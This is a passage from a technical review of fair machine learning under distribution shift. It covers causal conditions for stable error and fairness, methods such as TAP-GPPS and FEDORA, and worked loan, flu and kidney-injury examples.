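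The flu model that Singh and colleagues simulated makes a small example. It predicts flu (Y) from age group (Z, child or adult), exposure to the virus (E) and body temperature (T). The arrows are:

- D → Z and D → T
- Z → E, Z → Y and Z → T
- E → Y and E → T
- Y → T

The two arrows from D represent the sites' different age mixes and thermometers. D has no arrow into exposure (E) or flu (Y), so the distribution of exposure within each age group is the same at every site, and so is the chance of flu for people with the same age group and exposure.

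We use d-separation to check whether Y is independent of D given some set of variables. We trace every path between Y and D, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each path is closed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) sets out the rules. In a chain such as D → Z → Y, or a fork such as E ← Z → T, conditioning on the middle variable closes the path. For example, once we look only at adults, knowing a site's age mix doesn't further help us predict who has flu.

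A collider, where two arrows meet, behaves the opposite way. The path D → T ← Y is closed until we condition on T or on something that T affects. Suppose half the patients at each of two sites have flu. The first site measures temperature carefully and records a fever for 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without. The second site measures carelessly and records a fever for 60% and 40%. The site has no influence on who has flu, but a patient with a recorded fever has a 90% chance of flu at the first site and a 60% chance at the second. A model that uses temperature will be wrong at at least one of them.

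If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent. So Y is independent of D given Z alone, or given Z and E, but not given Z, E and T. Variables connected by an open path are usually dependent, although two effects could cancel exactly. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

### The conditions for a set of kept features

Let S, which may include Z, be the set of features the model keeps. Singh and colleagues give one condition for the error rate and one for each fairness metric.

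| What carries over to the target | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error rate at each value of S | Y is independent of D given S |
| Demographic parity gap | S is independent of D given Z |
| Equalized odds gap | S is independent of D given Y and Z |
| Gap in true positive rates | S is independent of D given Z, among people with Y=1 |

If S contains every feature and Z, the first condition is stable labelling and the third is stable presentation. In the flu example, age group and exposure together meet all four conditions. Pfohl and colleagues' result on gaps in the records depends on a condition similar to the first, that the model's inputs d-separate selection from Y.

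The first condition doesn't fix the overall error rate, which, like any population average, can still change with the group sizes.

### Only the group sizes can change

The error condition and the equalized odds condition are very restrictive together. Suppose the model keeps Z, and write W for the other features it keeps. The two conditions are then stable labelling and stable presentation for W, so by Bayes' rule, as in the first section, no group's base rate can change. The distribution of features within each group follows from that:

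P(w|z) = P(w|Y=1,z) · P(Y=1|z) + P(w|Y=0,z) · P(Y=0|z)

Every term on the right is now fixed, so P(W|Z) is fixed too, and only P(Z) can change. The kept features and the label can therefore undergo only a demographic shift. Any other change must affect features that the model has dropped, as the change in thermometers does in the flu example.

This conclusion relies on each group having a feature value that can occur with either label. Boege (2025) gives the general version of this requirement in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*. The conclusion follows if a graph of feature values and labels is connected, where a line joins a value to a label if they occur together. With a yes/no label, one feature value that occurs with both labels is enough to connect the graph.

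*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives a counterexample to that property for continuous variables. Two variables always lie on the same side of zero, and a third depends only on which side that is. Once we know either of the first two, the other adds no information about the third, yet both are related to it.

For a classifier, the exception occurs when the features determine the label. If everyone in band H repays, everyone in band L defaults, and there is no band M, the base rate can change freely without breaking either condition.

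Features that almost determine the label come close to this exception. Suppose a test is positive for 99.9% of sick people and 0.1% of healthy people, and the disease rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The chance of disease after a positive test rises only from 99.1% to 99.6%, and after a negative test it stays below 0.03%. Presentation is therefore exactly stable, and labelling is very nearly stable. With the weaker symptom in the first section, the same doubling raised the chance of disease given the symptom from 47% to 67%.

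Choosing another fairness metric allows few additional shifts. The error condition fixes P(Y|W,Z) and the demographic parity condition fixes P(W|Z). Their product is P(W,Y|Z), so again only the group sizes can change.

The condition for true positive rates applies directly only to positives, but it also fixes the mix of everyone with some chance of a positive label. In the loan example, repayers divide 20:50:80 between bands whose repayment chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the applicants must divide equally between the bands. The condition doesn't limit the number of people with no chance of a positive label, so a lender could attract any number of applicants who are certain to default without changing the true positive rate.

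A model that leaves out Z can stay accurate and fair under slightly more shifts. Suppose two groups of equal size share the same P(X|Y). Their base rates could move from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 without changing P(Y|X) or P(X|Y,Z), because the overall base rate is still 0.5.

### Choosing the features

Singh and colleagues turn the conditions into an algorithm, which takes a causal graph, labelled source data and a fairness metric:

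1. Train an ordinary classifier on every subset of the features and measure its error on held-out source data.
2. Starting with the lowest error, check each subset against the two conditions by d-separation.
3. Train a fair classifier on the first subset that passes, using the source data and any standard method.
4. If no subset passes, return no solution.

Twenty features already have about a million subsets. The researchers suggest shortening the search by discarding features that don't help prediction, or by starting from the direct causes of Y.

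If unlabelled target data are available, they reweight the source data to match the target's distribution of S. This matters because the best compromise between groups under a fairness constraint depends on the groups' sizes. When the model keeps Z, each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the source, because the distribution of features within each group hasn't changed. The lender can therefore calculate the weights from the number of people in each group who will apply, without seeing their application forms.

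### How far the worst-case guarantee goes

Singh and colleagues state a theorem for the case with no target data: among all predictors that satisfy the fairness metric, the one their algorithm trains has the lowest worst-case error over all target populations that meet the conditions. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, each on its own, but not equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal. It also assumes that people's chances of a positive label span the whole range from 0 to 1, because the best fair predictor then applies a threshold to each group.

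The proof uses a target domain where the kept features and the label have the same joint distribution as in the source domain, but the dropped features are pure noise. Using the dropped features gives no advantage there, so no fair predictor does better than the selected one. Every fair predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as high as the selected predictor's error in the source domain.

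That is less than the theorem states, because the selected predictor's error can rise above its source level when group sizes change. Suppose the chance r of repaying has density 2r in group A and 2(1 − r) in group B, so it tends to be higher in A. If A makes up 90% of the source, the most accurate rule with demographic parity accepts about 71% of each group. It is wrong about 25% of A and 42% of B, so its error rate approaches 42% in a target made up almost entirely of B. A rule that accepts the half of each group most likely to repay also satisfies demographic parity, and it is wrong about 30% of people whatever the group sizes.

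The theorem holds if the group sizes stay the same, because the kept features and the label then have the same distribution in every permitted population. The lender can therefore rely on it when the dropped features change in any way, but not when the mix of groups changes.

### The flu and kidney experiments

In the 2021 flu simulation, leaving temperature out of the model kept accuracy stable but left the model less fair between adults and children. Singh and colleagues then trained the same model with an equalized odds constraint on the source data, which made it much fairer on the target and reduced accuracy very little. They repeated the simulation 50 times with 2,000 patients per dataset. At the strongest shift, one age group grew from about half of the patients to 94%, and temperature readings became much noisier.

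When the shift was small, the method reduced accuracy without any benefit, because temperature was still a useful sign of flu. The researchers conclude that the choice of method depends on how large a shift the user expects.

Their measure of unfairness, like that of Roh and colleagues, compares each group's rate with an overall rate, so it can rise when only the group sizes change. For the model without temperature, the actual gap between groups can't depend on the site, because exposure has the same distribution at every site for a given age group and flu status.

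The second experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data covered 24,852 critical-care admissions between 2001 and 2012, and about a fifth of the patients developed the injury. Sex was the sensitive attribute. The researchers split the admissions at random into source and target, then created two shifts by removing half of the women from the source data and deleting the result of a blood urea test, one of the best predictors, for half of the target patients. They used a simplified causal graph to select the model's features, and excluded only the urea test.

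The table gives median results over 50 runs. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures accuracy in a way that suits rare outcomes. Guessing would score about 0.21 here.

| Features | Fairness constraint | Equalized odds violation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | no | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| All but the urea test | no | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All | yes | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| All but the urea test | yes | 0.019 | 0.645 |

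Singh and colleagues report that their method reduced the fairness violation by 47% with a 0.8% loss in AUPRC. Both figures compare the two models that exclude the urea test, so they measure the effect of the fairness constraint. With the constraint, the model that used every feature reached the same violation of 0.019. Dropping the test improved accuracy by about 0.025 in AUPRC but did not improve fairness once the constraint was in place.

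The researchers call this preliminary evidence. They replaced missing urea results with the average value, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing features from the harm of filling gaps crudely. They planned further tests across hospitals and time periods.

Splitting the data randomly and then removing women at random changes only the proportions of the sexes in the features that the model kept. This is the one shift the conditions allow, so we also can't learn from the experiment how often real hospitals differ in this way.

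### When no feature set qualifies

The algorithm fails for the new branch in the loan example. Group B's applicants had moved down the bands, while each band's repayment chance stayed the same. If the lender keeps the band as a feature, the equalized odds condition fails because B's repayers are distributed differently over the bands than before. If the lender drops the band, group membership is the only remaining input, and the error condition fails because B's chance of repaying has fallen from 0.50 to 0.42. In general, the algorithm can't handle a shift in a direct cause of the label.

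The algorithm also can't handle a direct shift in the label. If an arrow runs from D to Y, no choice of features can block that path, so the error condition always fails. The equalized odds condition can still hold. In the group prevalence shift that Asiaee and Aryan studied, a fixed classifier keeps the same true and false positive rates, but the algorithm would return no solution because it also requires stable errors.

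Singh and colleagues use a small example to prove that fairness can fail even when accurate prediction carries over. Two groups of equal size have Z=0 and Z=1, and the outcome is a number instead of a yes/no label:

X = Z + γ · D · Z + noise

Y = X + Z + noise

In the target, X rises by an unknown amount γ only for the group with Z=1. The relationship between Y and the pair (X, Z) is the same in both domains. In the source, the most accurate linear predictor with demographic parity is 1 + X − Z, which averages 1 in both groups. In the target, it averages 1 + γ in the group with Z=1 and still 1 in the other. The right correction depends on γ, which can't be determined from the source data.

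The paper describes γ as measurement error that affects one group. But in its equations Y depends on the altered value of X, so γ changes the feature itself, not just its measurement. If an instrument had misread X while Y depended on the correct value, P(Y|X,Z) would have changed as well, and accuracy would have failed along with fairness.

### Checking the conditions

Most of the conditions involve Y, so testing them requires labels from the target. The exception is the demographic parity condition, which compares features within each group and needs only unlabelled data. (Schrouff and colleagues ran tests of this kind on hospital data, with some target labels.)

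Unlabelled data can nevertheless rule out the pair of conditions for equalized odds. If the model keeps Z and some feature value in each group can occur with either label, the pair implies that features within each group have the same distribution in both domains. The lender at the new branch can see from application forms that the distribution of B's features has changed, so labelling or presentation must have changed. If the distributions matched, that would not show that both conditions hold, because P(Y|X,Z) could still have changed.

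Users have to supply the causal graph, and Singh and colleagues (2021) advise them to assume an independence only when they have good grounds for it. If the graph assumes fewer independences, the algorithm may return no solution, but that is better than a model that turns out to be unfair. When data from several domains are available, causal discovery methods can suggest a graph for experts to check. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that adaptive methods such as CACM still take the graph as an input, and that practitioners choose a fairness criterion without knowing which one they can satisfy under the graph without losing accuracy.

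Later evidence also casts doubt on dropping features for the sake of stability. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models limited to likely causes of the label, both in the original domain and in new ones. Adding features that the label affects, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, also improved accuracy in new domains.

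The comparison isn't an exact test of Singh and colleagues' algorithm, which drops only features that would break its conditions and kept most of the blood tests in the kidney study. But the findings agree with the flu simulation results at small shifts. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the label. If the distribution of such a variable differs between domains, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, and there may be no stable set of recorded features. Extra features can then improve accuracy by acting as proxies for the missing variable. These studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the extra features would narrow or widen an equalized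 odds gap.

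## What can be guaranteed in a new domain without its labels?

A lender that opens a new branch has application forms within weeks, but it may wait years to learn who repays. The forms give each applicant's features and group, so the lender can calculate the share of each group that its classifier accepts and check demographic parity without any assumption about labels. Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all depend on the label Y, whether the applicant repays. The lender can estimate them before repayment data arrive only by assuming that some conditional distribution has stayed the same.

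### One set of forms, two explanations

Suppose group A's applicants at the new branch fall evenly into the three bands, as before, while 7/15 of group B's fall into L, 5/15 into M and 3/15 into H. The lender still accepts only band H. Stable labelling and stable presentation both fit these shares exactly, but they lead to different conclusions about group B.

| Group B | First branch | New branch if labelling is stable | New branch if presentation is stable |
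|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Base rate | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.167 |
| True positive rate | 0.533 | 0.381 | 0.533 |
| False positive rate | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.133 |
| Precision | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.444 |
| Share of wrong decisions | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.189 |

If labelling is stable, loans to B are as likely to be repaid as before, but reliable borrowers in B are less likely to get one than reliable borrowers in A. If presentation is stable, reliable borrowers in both groups have the same chance of getting one, but more than half of the loans to B will end in default. A lender concerned with fairness would want to lend more to B in the first case, while a lender concerned with avoiding losses would want to lend less to B in the second.

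Collecting more forms doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because both predict the same shares. Other explanations are possible too, since the forms would look the same if every applicant from B in band H were going to default.

However, the forms can sometimes rule out stable presentation. At the first branch, a third of B's repayers and a third of its defaulters were in band M, so under stable presentation a third of B's applicants at the new branch must be in band M, whatever the base rate. Shares of 40%, 40% and 20% across the three bands would refute the assumption. The forms can never refute stable labelling, because it allows any distribution over the bands. A close fit to stable presentation is only weak evidence for it with three bands, but would be stronger evidence with dozens of features, because such a fit would then be a surprising coincidence under stable labelling.

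The lender could learn much more from a few outcomes. Of twenty loans to B in band H, about 16 would be repaid under stable labelling and about 9 under stable presentation.

### Reweighting old records under stable labelling

A lender that assumes stable labelling can reweight its old repayment records. Each record's weight is the density ratio, which is the ratio of target share to source share used earlier. For B the weights are again 1.4, 1 and 0.6 in bands L, M and H. Its 20, 50 and 80 repayers then count as 28, 50 and 48, which gives a true positive rate of 48/126, or 0.381. The lender can also use the weights in training, by minimizing the weighted errors and requiring the groups' weighted true positive rates to match.

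This calculation requires knowing who belongs to which group in both domains. According to Chen and colleagues, *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) studied demographic parity under covariate shift for a classifier that has no access to group membership. The paper developed two methods, prevalence-constrained and target-fair covariate shift.

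The loan example shows why missing group data is a serious obstacle. Suppose the new branch has 300 applicants from each group but doesn't record anyone's group. The lender sees 240 people in L, 200 in M and 160 in H. Half of every band at the first branch came from B, so the lender might assume the same here and assign 80 of the 160 acceptances to each group. It would then estimate an acceptance rate of 0.267 for both groups, when the true rates are 0.333 for A and 0.200 for B. Stable labelling fixes P(Y|X,Z) but lets P(Z|X) change, so inferring group from the features requires a further assumption.

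### The cost of poor overlap

Reweighting also fails when the target contains many people of a kind that was rare at the source. Suppose the first branch had 195 applicants from B in band L, 100 in M and only 5 in H, of whom 4 repaid. The new branch has 100 applicants from B in each band, so each of the five records in band H gets a weight of 20, and the estimated true positive rate is 0.53. If one more of those five people had defaulted, the estimate would have been 0.46.

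To control such errors, Rezaei and colleagues require the average weight over the target population to be finite. Two bell curves with the same spread and different means meet this condition, although Rezaei and colleagues say that even a slight difference in means violates it. If the means are d standard deviations apart, the average weight is e^(d²), which is always finite, even though individual weights have no upper limit. But the average is infinite if the target's variance is at least twice the source's.

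The worry about seemingly mild shifts is still justified, because small differences add up across features. If 100 independent features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, the combined distance d is 3 and the average weight is about 8,100. Dividing the number of source records by this average gives a rough estimate of how many unweighted records would be equally informative, which is about one for 10,000 source records.

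### Playing against the worst case

To avoid depending on huge weights, Rezaei and colleagues set up a game between a predictor and an adversary. The predictor chooses a probability of Y=1 for each person. The adversary chooses label probabilities for the target population that make the predictor's loss as large as possible, but it can't choose freely:

- Applied to the source population, its labels must reproduce certain averages in the source data, such as the average of each feature among positives.
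- The number of positives it assigns to each group in the target must match an estimate, which comes from a first run of the game without any fairness requirement.

The predictor is also penalized in proportion to the difference between the groups' true positive rates. The target has no true labels, so the penalty uses the adversary's labels. The size of the penalty is then adjusted until the estimated difference is zero.

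Without the penalty, the model computes odds from a weighted sum of the features, then raises them to the power of the source density divided by the target density. If the two densities are equal, odds of 4 to 1 stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If similar applicants are twenty times as common in the target as in the source, the odds become 4^(1/20), or about 1.07 to 1, a probability of 52%. Predictions therefore move toward 50% for people who are less common in the source than in the target, whereas reweighting would rely heavily on the few similar source records.

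The researchers tested this on four datasets: COMPAS, German credit records, a survey of drug use, and a set of 452 heart patients with 279 features each. They sorted people along the direction in which the features vary most, then drew source and target samples from different parts of it. They tried three strengths of shift on each dataset and repeated each test ten times. In the two stronger settings, the sampling curve for the source was half or a third as wide as the one for the target, which makes reweighting difficult.

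The method had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those, it also matched or beat the best competitor on prediction error. On the heart data, it had the smallest gap but made slightly more errors. On the drug data, its gap started high and became competitive only as the shift grew. The drug results were also sensitive to the accuracy of the density estimates, which used only two summary dimensions.

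A zero gap under the adversary's labels doesn't guarantee a zero gap under the real labels. The method makes the predictor conservative, and the argument that it is fair depends on experiments like these.

### When only one group has shifted

Havaldar and colleagues looked for a method that avoids estimating densities and works under asymmetric shift, in which one group's features move and the other's don't. They explain why asymmetric shift causes problems for a classifier trained on the labelled source data while making the two groups' representations match in the unlabelled target data. Matching places the group that moved on top of the group that stayed, but all the labelled examples in that region come from the group that stayed, so the classifier applies a rule learned from that group to the group that moved.

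Their own method adds a term to the training objective that depends on the model's uncertainty about people in the target. Let r be the source density at x divided by the target density. The difference between the target loss and the source loss is the average over the target of (1 − r) times the loss at x, and 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r). The loss at x depends on unknown labels, so the researchers replace it with the model's entropy, its uncertainty as judged by its own predictions, multiplied by a constant ε:

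target loss ≤ source loss + ε × target average of [e^(−r) × entropy at x]

The constant ε must be at least each label's true probability divided by its predicted probability, for every person. If an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting and the model predicts 10%, ε must be at least 2. If the model predicts 1%, ε must be at least 20.

Training to reduce the right-hand side makes the model more confident about unfamiliar people, the opposite of what Rezaei and colleagues' method does. This helps if the model's initial predictions about them are right. If they are wrong, growing confidence raises the ε that the bound requires, but the training procedure keeps ε fixed. Training therefore starts on source data alone, to make the early predictions reasonable. A second network learns the values of r, and a third term makes the two groups' representations match in the target domain.

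In Havaldar and colleagues' 2023 tests on Adult, Communities and Crime, the heart data and the drug data, their method gave the best trade-offs between error and the equalized odds gap. On Adult, its error rate was about 15% and its gap about 0.075. Two standard ways of estimating density ratios were much less stable, and on the drug data the variance of their error rates was up to 20 to 40 times as large. The method of Rezaei and colleagues did worse on all four datasets, which Havaldar and colleagues attribute to its density estimates. When only one group shifted, Havaldar and colleagues' method had a gap on Adult and the heart data as little as half that of competitors with similar error rates. On Communities and Crime, an ordinary neural network did about as well.

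These results are weak evidence about whether equalized odds will hold in other domains. The third term aligns whole groups without regard to labels, which guarantees demographic parity but can work against equalized odds when base rates differ between groups. Both teams also selected their source and target samples using only features and group, which ensured that labelling was stable across the samples.

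### Estimating base rates under stable presentation

A lender that trusts stable presentation knows the true and false positive rates at the new branch, since they are the same as before, but it doesn't know each group's base rate. Asiaee and Aryan's algorithm, TAP-GPPS, estimates the base rates from unlabelled data, corrects the scores and then chooses thresholds.

The first step can use the acceptance rate, which equals FPR + π · (TPR − FPR) in a group with base rate π. The lender knows everything in this equation except π. For B,

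π = (0.200 − 0.133) / (0.533 − 0.133) = 0.167

This is black-box shift estimation. Asiaee and Aryan also use expectation maximization, an older method that works with scores. It first averages the old scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over B's new applicants, which gives 0.42. That is the base rate under stable labelling, but the method uses it only as a first guess. It corrects the scores for a base rate of 0.42 and averages them again to get 0.36, then repeats these steps with each new average until the figure stops changing, at 0.167.

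The estimate can be rough. With 300 applicants from B, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.023. Dividing by TPR − FPR gives a standard error of 0.058 for the base rate, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.28. For a weak classifier with a TPR − FPR of 0.1, the standard error would be four times as large. In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic experiments, about 500 target cases per group were enough to bring the demographic parity gap below 0.05.

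In the second step, the lender converts each score to odds, multiplies them by the ratio of the group's new prior odds to its old ones, and converts the result back to a score. Group B's prior odds fell from 1 to 1/5, so its scores become 0.05, 0.17 and 0.44. If the old scores were calibrated within the group, the new ones are too.

The lender can now also estimate its error rate without labels. In each group it is

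π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR

which for B comes to 0.189, as in the table. For the third step, the algorithm tries a range of acceptance levels. At each level it finds the threshold for each group that accepts that share of its members, and it keeps the level with the lowest estimated error.

### What the thresholds do to equalized odds

On Adult, resampled to have the base rates shown, TAP-GPPS almost eliminated the demographic parity gap between the sexes:

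| Base rates in target | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, TAP-GPPS | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | not reported | 0.806 |

The cost in accuracy was half a percentage point when the base rates were close and 2.5 points when they were further apart.

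Little of this success depends on stable presentation. The correction multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same factor, so it never changes the order of scores within the group. The top third of B is the same people with or without it. In a synthetic test where the groups' base rates moved from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3, Asiaee and Aryan also equalized acceptance rates using uncorrected scores. The gap fell from 0.106 to 0.023, compared with 0.020 for TAP-GPPS. The difference between the two methods is well within the variation between runs. The correction does add calibrated scores and an estimate of the error rate, which help in choosing how many people to accept.

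Enforcing demographic parity in that test also raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in precision from 0.14 to 0.23. The researchers present this as the familiar conflict between fairness criteria. Under stable presentation, the equalized odds gap was already small, so any change to one group's threshold was likely to widen it.

If labelling is stable, the same change can have the opposite effect. To accept a third of B at the new branch, the lender could accept all of band H and a random 40% of band M. The table shows the equalized odds gap under each assumption, measured as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates.

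| Assumption | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable labelling | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Stable presentation | 0 | 0.27 |

A lender with only application forms can always restore demographic parity, but it can't tell whether doing so has removed most of the violation of equalized odds or caused a large one.

### Limits on the damage before any target data exist

Sometimes the lender doesn't yet know where the next branch will be. It can then ask how unfair its classifier could become if the shift stays within a certain size. Chen and colleagues work this out for true positive rates under stable labelling. For each group they measure the shift by

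distance = √( sum over x of p(x,z) · [q_target(x|z) − q_source(x|z)]² )

where p(x,z) is the chance of a positive label and q(x|z) is the share of the group with features x. A change therefore counts for more among people who are likely to be positives. At the new branch, B's share of applicants rose by 2/15 in band L and fell by 2/15 in band H, so the distance is √((0.2 + 0.8) × (2/15)²), or 0.133.

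The user chooses the largest distance to guard against. Of all the feature distributions within that distance, one gives the group its lowest true positive rate, l, and another its highest, u. The bound for two groups is then

gap in true positive rates ≤ the larger of (u_A − l_B) and (u_B − l_A)

To find l and u, Chen and colleagues treat distributions as points in space. The permitted distributions lie where a ball around the source meets the plane of distributions that add up to 1. The true positive rate depends only on the angles between a point and two fixed directions.

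With a limit of 0.133, B's true positive rate could fall from 0.533 to 0.36 or rise to 0.67. If A's applicants don't change, the gap can be at most 0.17. The actual gap at the new branch is 0.15, close to this bound. If both groups can move that far, the bound rises to 0.31, a gap that would require them to move in opposite directions.

Choosing the limit is hard. Measuring the distance requires the target's application forms, and a lender who has those can calculate the true positive rate of 0.381 directly, without a bound. The bound is useful before the lender has the forms, for deciding how large a shift a classifier could tolerate.

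Under stable presentation, equalized odds needs no bound and the one for demographic parity is simpler. If each group's base rate changes by at most b, which may differ between groups, then

gap in target ≤ gap at source + sum over the two groups of b × |TPR − FPR|

When B's base rate falls by 0.333 and A's stays the same, the bound is 0.133, which exactly equals the gap. If both base rates fall by 0.333, there is no gap, but the bound is 0.267 because it ignores the direction of the changes. Chen and colleagues also point out that the bound grows with TPR − FPR, so its guarantee is weakest for the classifiers that best separate positives from negatives.

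### Are the bounds tight enough to use?

Looseness is a bigger problem for the covariate shift bound on demographic parity. In the earlier model where applicants improve their features to reach a threshold, the gap was 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound allows a gap of 0.31. It adds the two groups' changes although they go in the same direction, and it assumes the worst arrangement within each group. (The formula that Chen and colleagues print for this model omits a square root that their theorem requires. It would allow a gap of only 0.03 if A alone could improve, when the real gap would be 0.10.)

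In the 2022 census comparison, this bound was informative at only some thresholds. Chen and colleagues also tested the base-rate bound there, on the same state four years later. It overestimated the change in the parity gap but had the same order of magnitude. A user can therefore treat it as a warning that a small gap might become large, but not as a guarantee that the gap will stay small. Chen and colleagues add that when both kinds of shift occur together, a user can apply one bound after the other only if they know the distribution in between.

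The H-divergence measures the size of a shift by how well a classifier from some fixed family could distinguish source from target examples. According to Chen and colleagues, *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study equality of opportunity and equalized odds. The measure suits data with many features, where densities are hard to estimate. But when it compares features alone, it can't detect a change in labelling. In the example that opened this section, the divergence would be the same under both explanations, even though only one preserves equalized odds. A guarantee therefore still needs an assumption about the labels.

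### Training for domains nobody has seen

Another approach, domain generalization, trains a model on several source domains in the hope that what they have in common will also hold in a new one. Zhao and colleagues classify FATDM, the method of Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023) in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, as domain generalization. FATDM uses multiple source domains and no target data, whereas they list the work of Schumann and colleagues as using target data. Zhao and colleagues describe FATDM as dealing with covariate shift without explicitly considering changes in the link between label and group. Their own method, FEDORA, is meant to handle both.

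FEDORA assumes that P(Y|X,Z) is the same in every domain, which its definition of covariate shift doesn't require. On its own, this added assumption would constrain almost nothing. If the sources contain only photographs and the target only drawings, no image occurs in both, and we can't learn from the photographs alone how anyone would label a drawing.

The guarantee depends mostly on a second assumption, that every image comes from three hidden factors: a semantic factor that encodes the label, a sensitive factor that encodes the group, and a style factor that differs between domains. The semantic and sensitive factors have the same possible values in every domain. Under this assumption, changing an image's style or group does not change its label.

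The method first trains networks to split images into semantic, style and sensitive factors and to rebuild the images from those factors. For each training image, it then generates another with the same semantic factor and randomly chosen style and sensitive factors. The classifier learns to give both images the same prediction, while a penalty limits the demographic parity gap in the original and generated images. The generated images break the link between label and group, so relying on that link helps the classifier less during training.

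Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the demographic parity gap in an unseen domain:

gap in target ≤ average gap in sources + √2 × (distance from target to nearest source) + √2 × (largest distance between sources)

The distance in the bound is Jensen–Shannon, which is 0 for identical distributions and √(ln 2), about 0.83, for distributions that share no values. Photographs and drawings share none, so the second term alone is 1.18. A demographic parity gap can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information in the case that motivates the method.

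For milder shifts, the bound as printed can be wrong. Suppose B makes up 10% of applicants at both branches of the lender, and its bands change as before. The distance between the branches is 0.037, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.05, but the actual gap is 0.133. The bound fails because the distance shrinks with B's share of the population and the gap doesn't. When group sizes stay fixed, dividing the distances by p(1 − p), where p is either group's share, corrects the bound, which then allows a gap of up to 0.59.

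The 2023 experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Each domain served in turn as the target, with the rest as sources. In FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, the domains were seven racial categories, the label was whether the person was 50 or older, and the groups were men and women. In the second dataset, the task was to tell indoor from outdoor photographs, the domains were periods of years, and the groups were photographs from North America and photographs from elsewhere. The parity score is 1 when both groups have the same rate of positive predictions.

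| Method | FairFace: parity score | FairFace: accuracy | Indoor or outdoor: parity score | Indoor or outdoor: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 93.1% | 0.80 | 68.8% |
| FATDM | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.84 | 80.2% |
| FEDORA | 0.70 | 93.4% | 0.92 | 83.1% |

Some weak results don't show in the averages. When white faces were the unseen domain, FEDORA's parity score was 0.52 (standard deviation 0.17), and two other methods scored 0.51.

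A later benchmark, *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), made the task harder by using 100,000 faces from photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, which differ far more than the domains in FairFace do. Human annotators labelled every image. The researchers compared six methods at predicting whether a face was elderly, again holding out one domain at a time.

With men and women as the groups, FEDORA had the smallest gaps of the six methods, 0.125 for demographic parity and 0.132 for equalized odds, compared with 0.133 and 0.152 for FATDM. On FairFace, FEDORA's gaps were 0.105 and 0.102. With Black and non-Black faces as the groups, its gaps on the new dataset were 0.160 and 0.146, and FATDM's were almost the same. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also trained five ordinary fairness methods on all four kinds of image together, so none was unseen. These methods had demographic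 parity gaps of 0.071 to 0.092 between men and women.

The ranking calls for some caution because two of the benchmark's researchers also worked on FEDORA. The comparison also omits fairness figures for ordinary training on an unseen domain, so it doesn't show how much unfairness any of the six methods removed. The methods may also lower accuracy. In a separate test on the same images, ordinary training predicted age correctly 88% of the time in unseen domains, compared with 82% for FEDORA.

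## What goes wrong when P(Y|X,Z) changes, and how often does it change?

Suppose the same kinds of people apply as before, in the same proportions, but their chances of a positive label change. A fixed classifier still accepts the same share of each group, because acceptance rates don't depend on labels, so demographic parity still holds. True positive rates, false positive rates and precision all depend on p(x,z), the chance of a positive label, and will usually change. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) prove both points in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*. Because the applications look the same as before, a lender can't detect this shift until it sees who repays.

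P(Y|X,Z) can change because of a change in the world, in how the label is recorded, or in how people come to be included in the records, or because the classifier itself affects decisions.

### A cause that nobody recorded

Suppose repayment depends partly on having a steady job, which the lender doesn't record. At the first branch, half of group B's applicants in each band have one. Those with a steady job repay with probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in bands L, M and H, and those without one with probability 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, as before. At a second branch, a large employer has closed and none of B's applicants has a steady job. The last column of the table gives a variant in which a steady job matters only in band H, where the probability of repayment is 0.95 with one and 0.65 without.

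| | Either group, first branch | Group B, second branch: job matters in every band | Group B, second branch: job matters only in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in L, M, H | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Repayers in L, M, H | 20, 50, 80 | 10, 40, 70 | 20, 50, 65 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| True positive rate | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.481 |
| False positive rate | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
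| Precision | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

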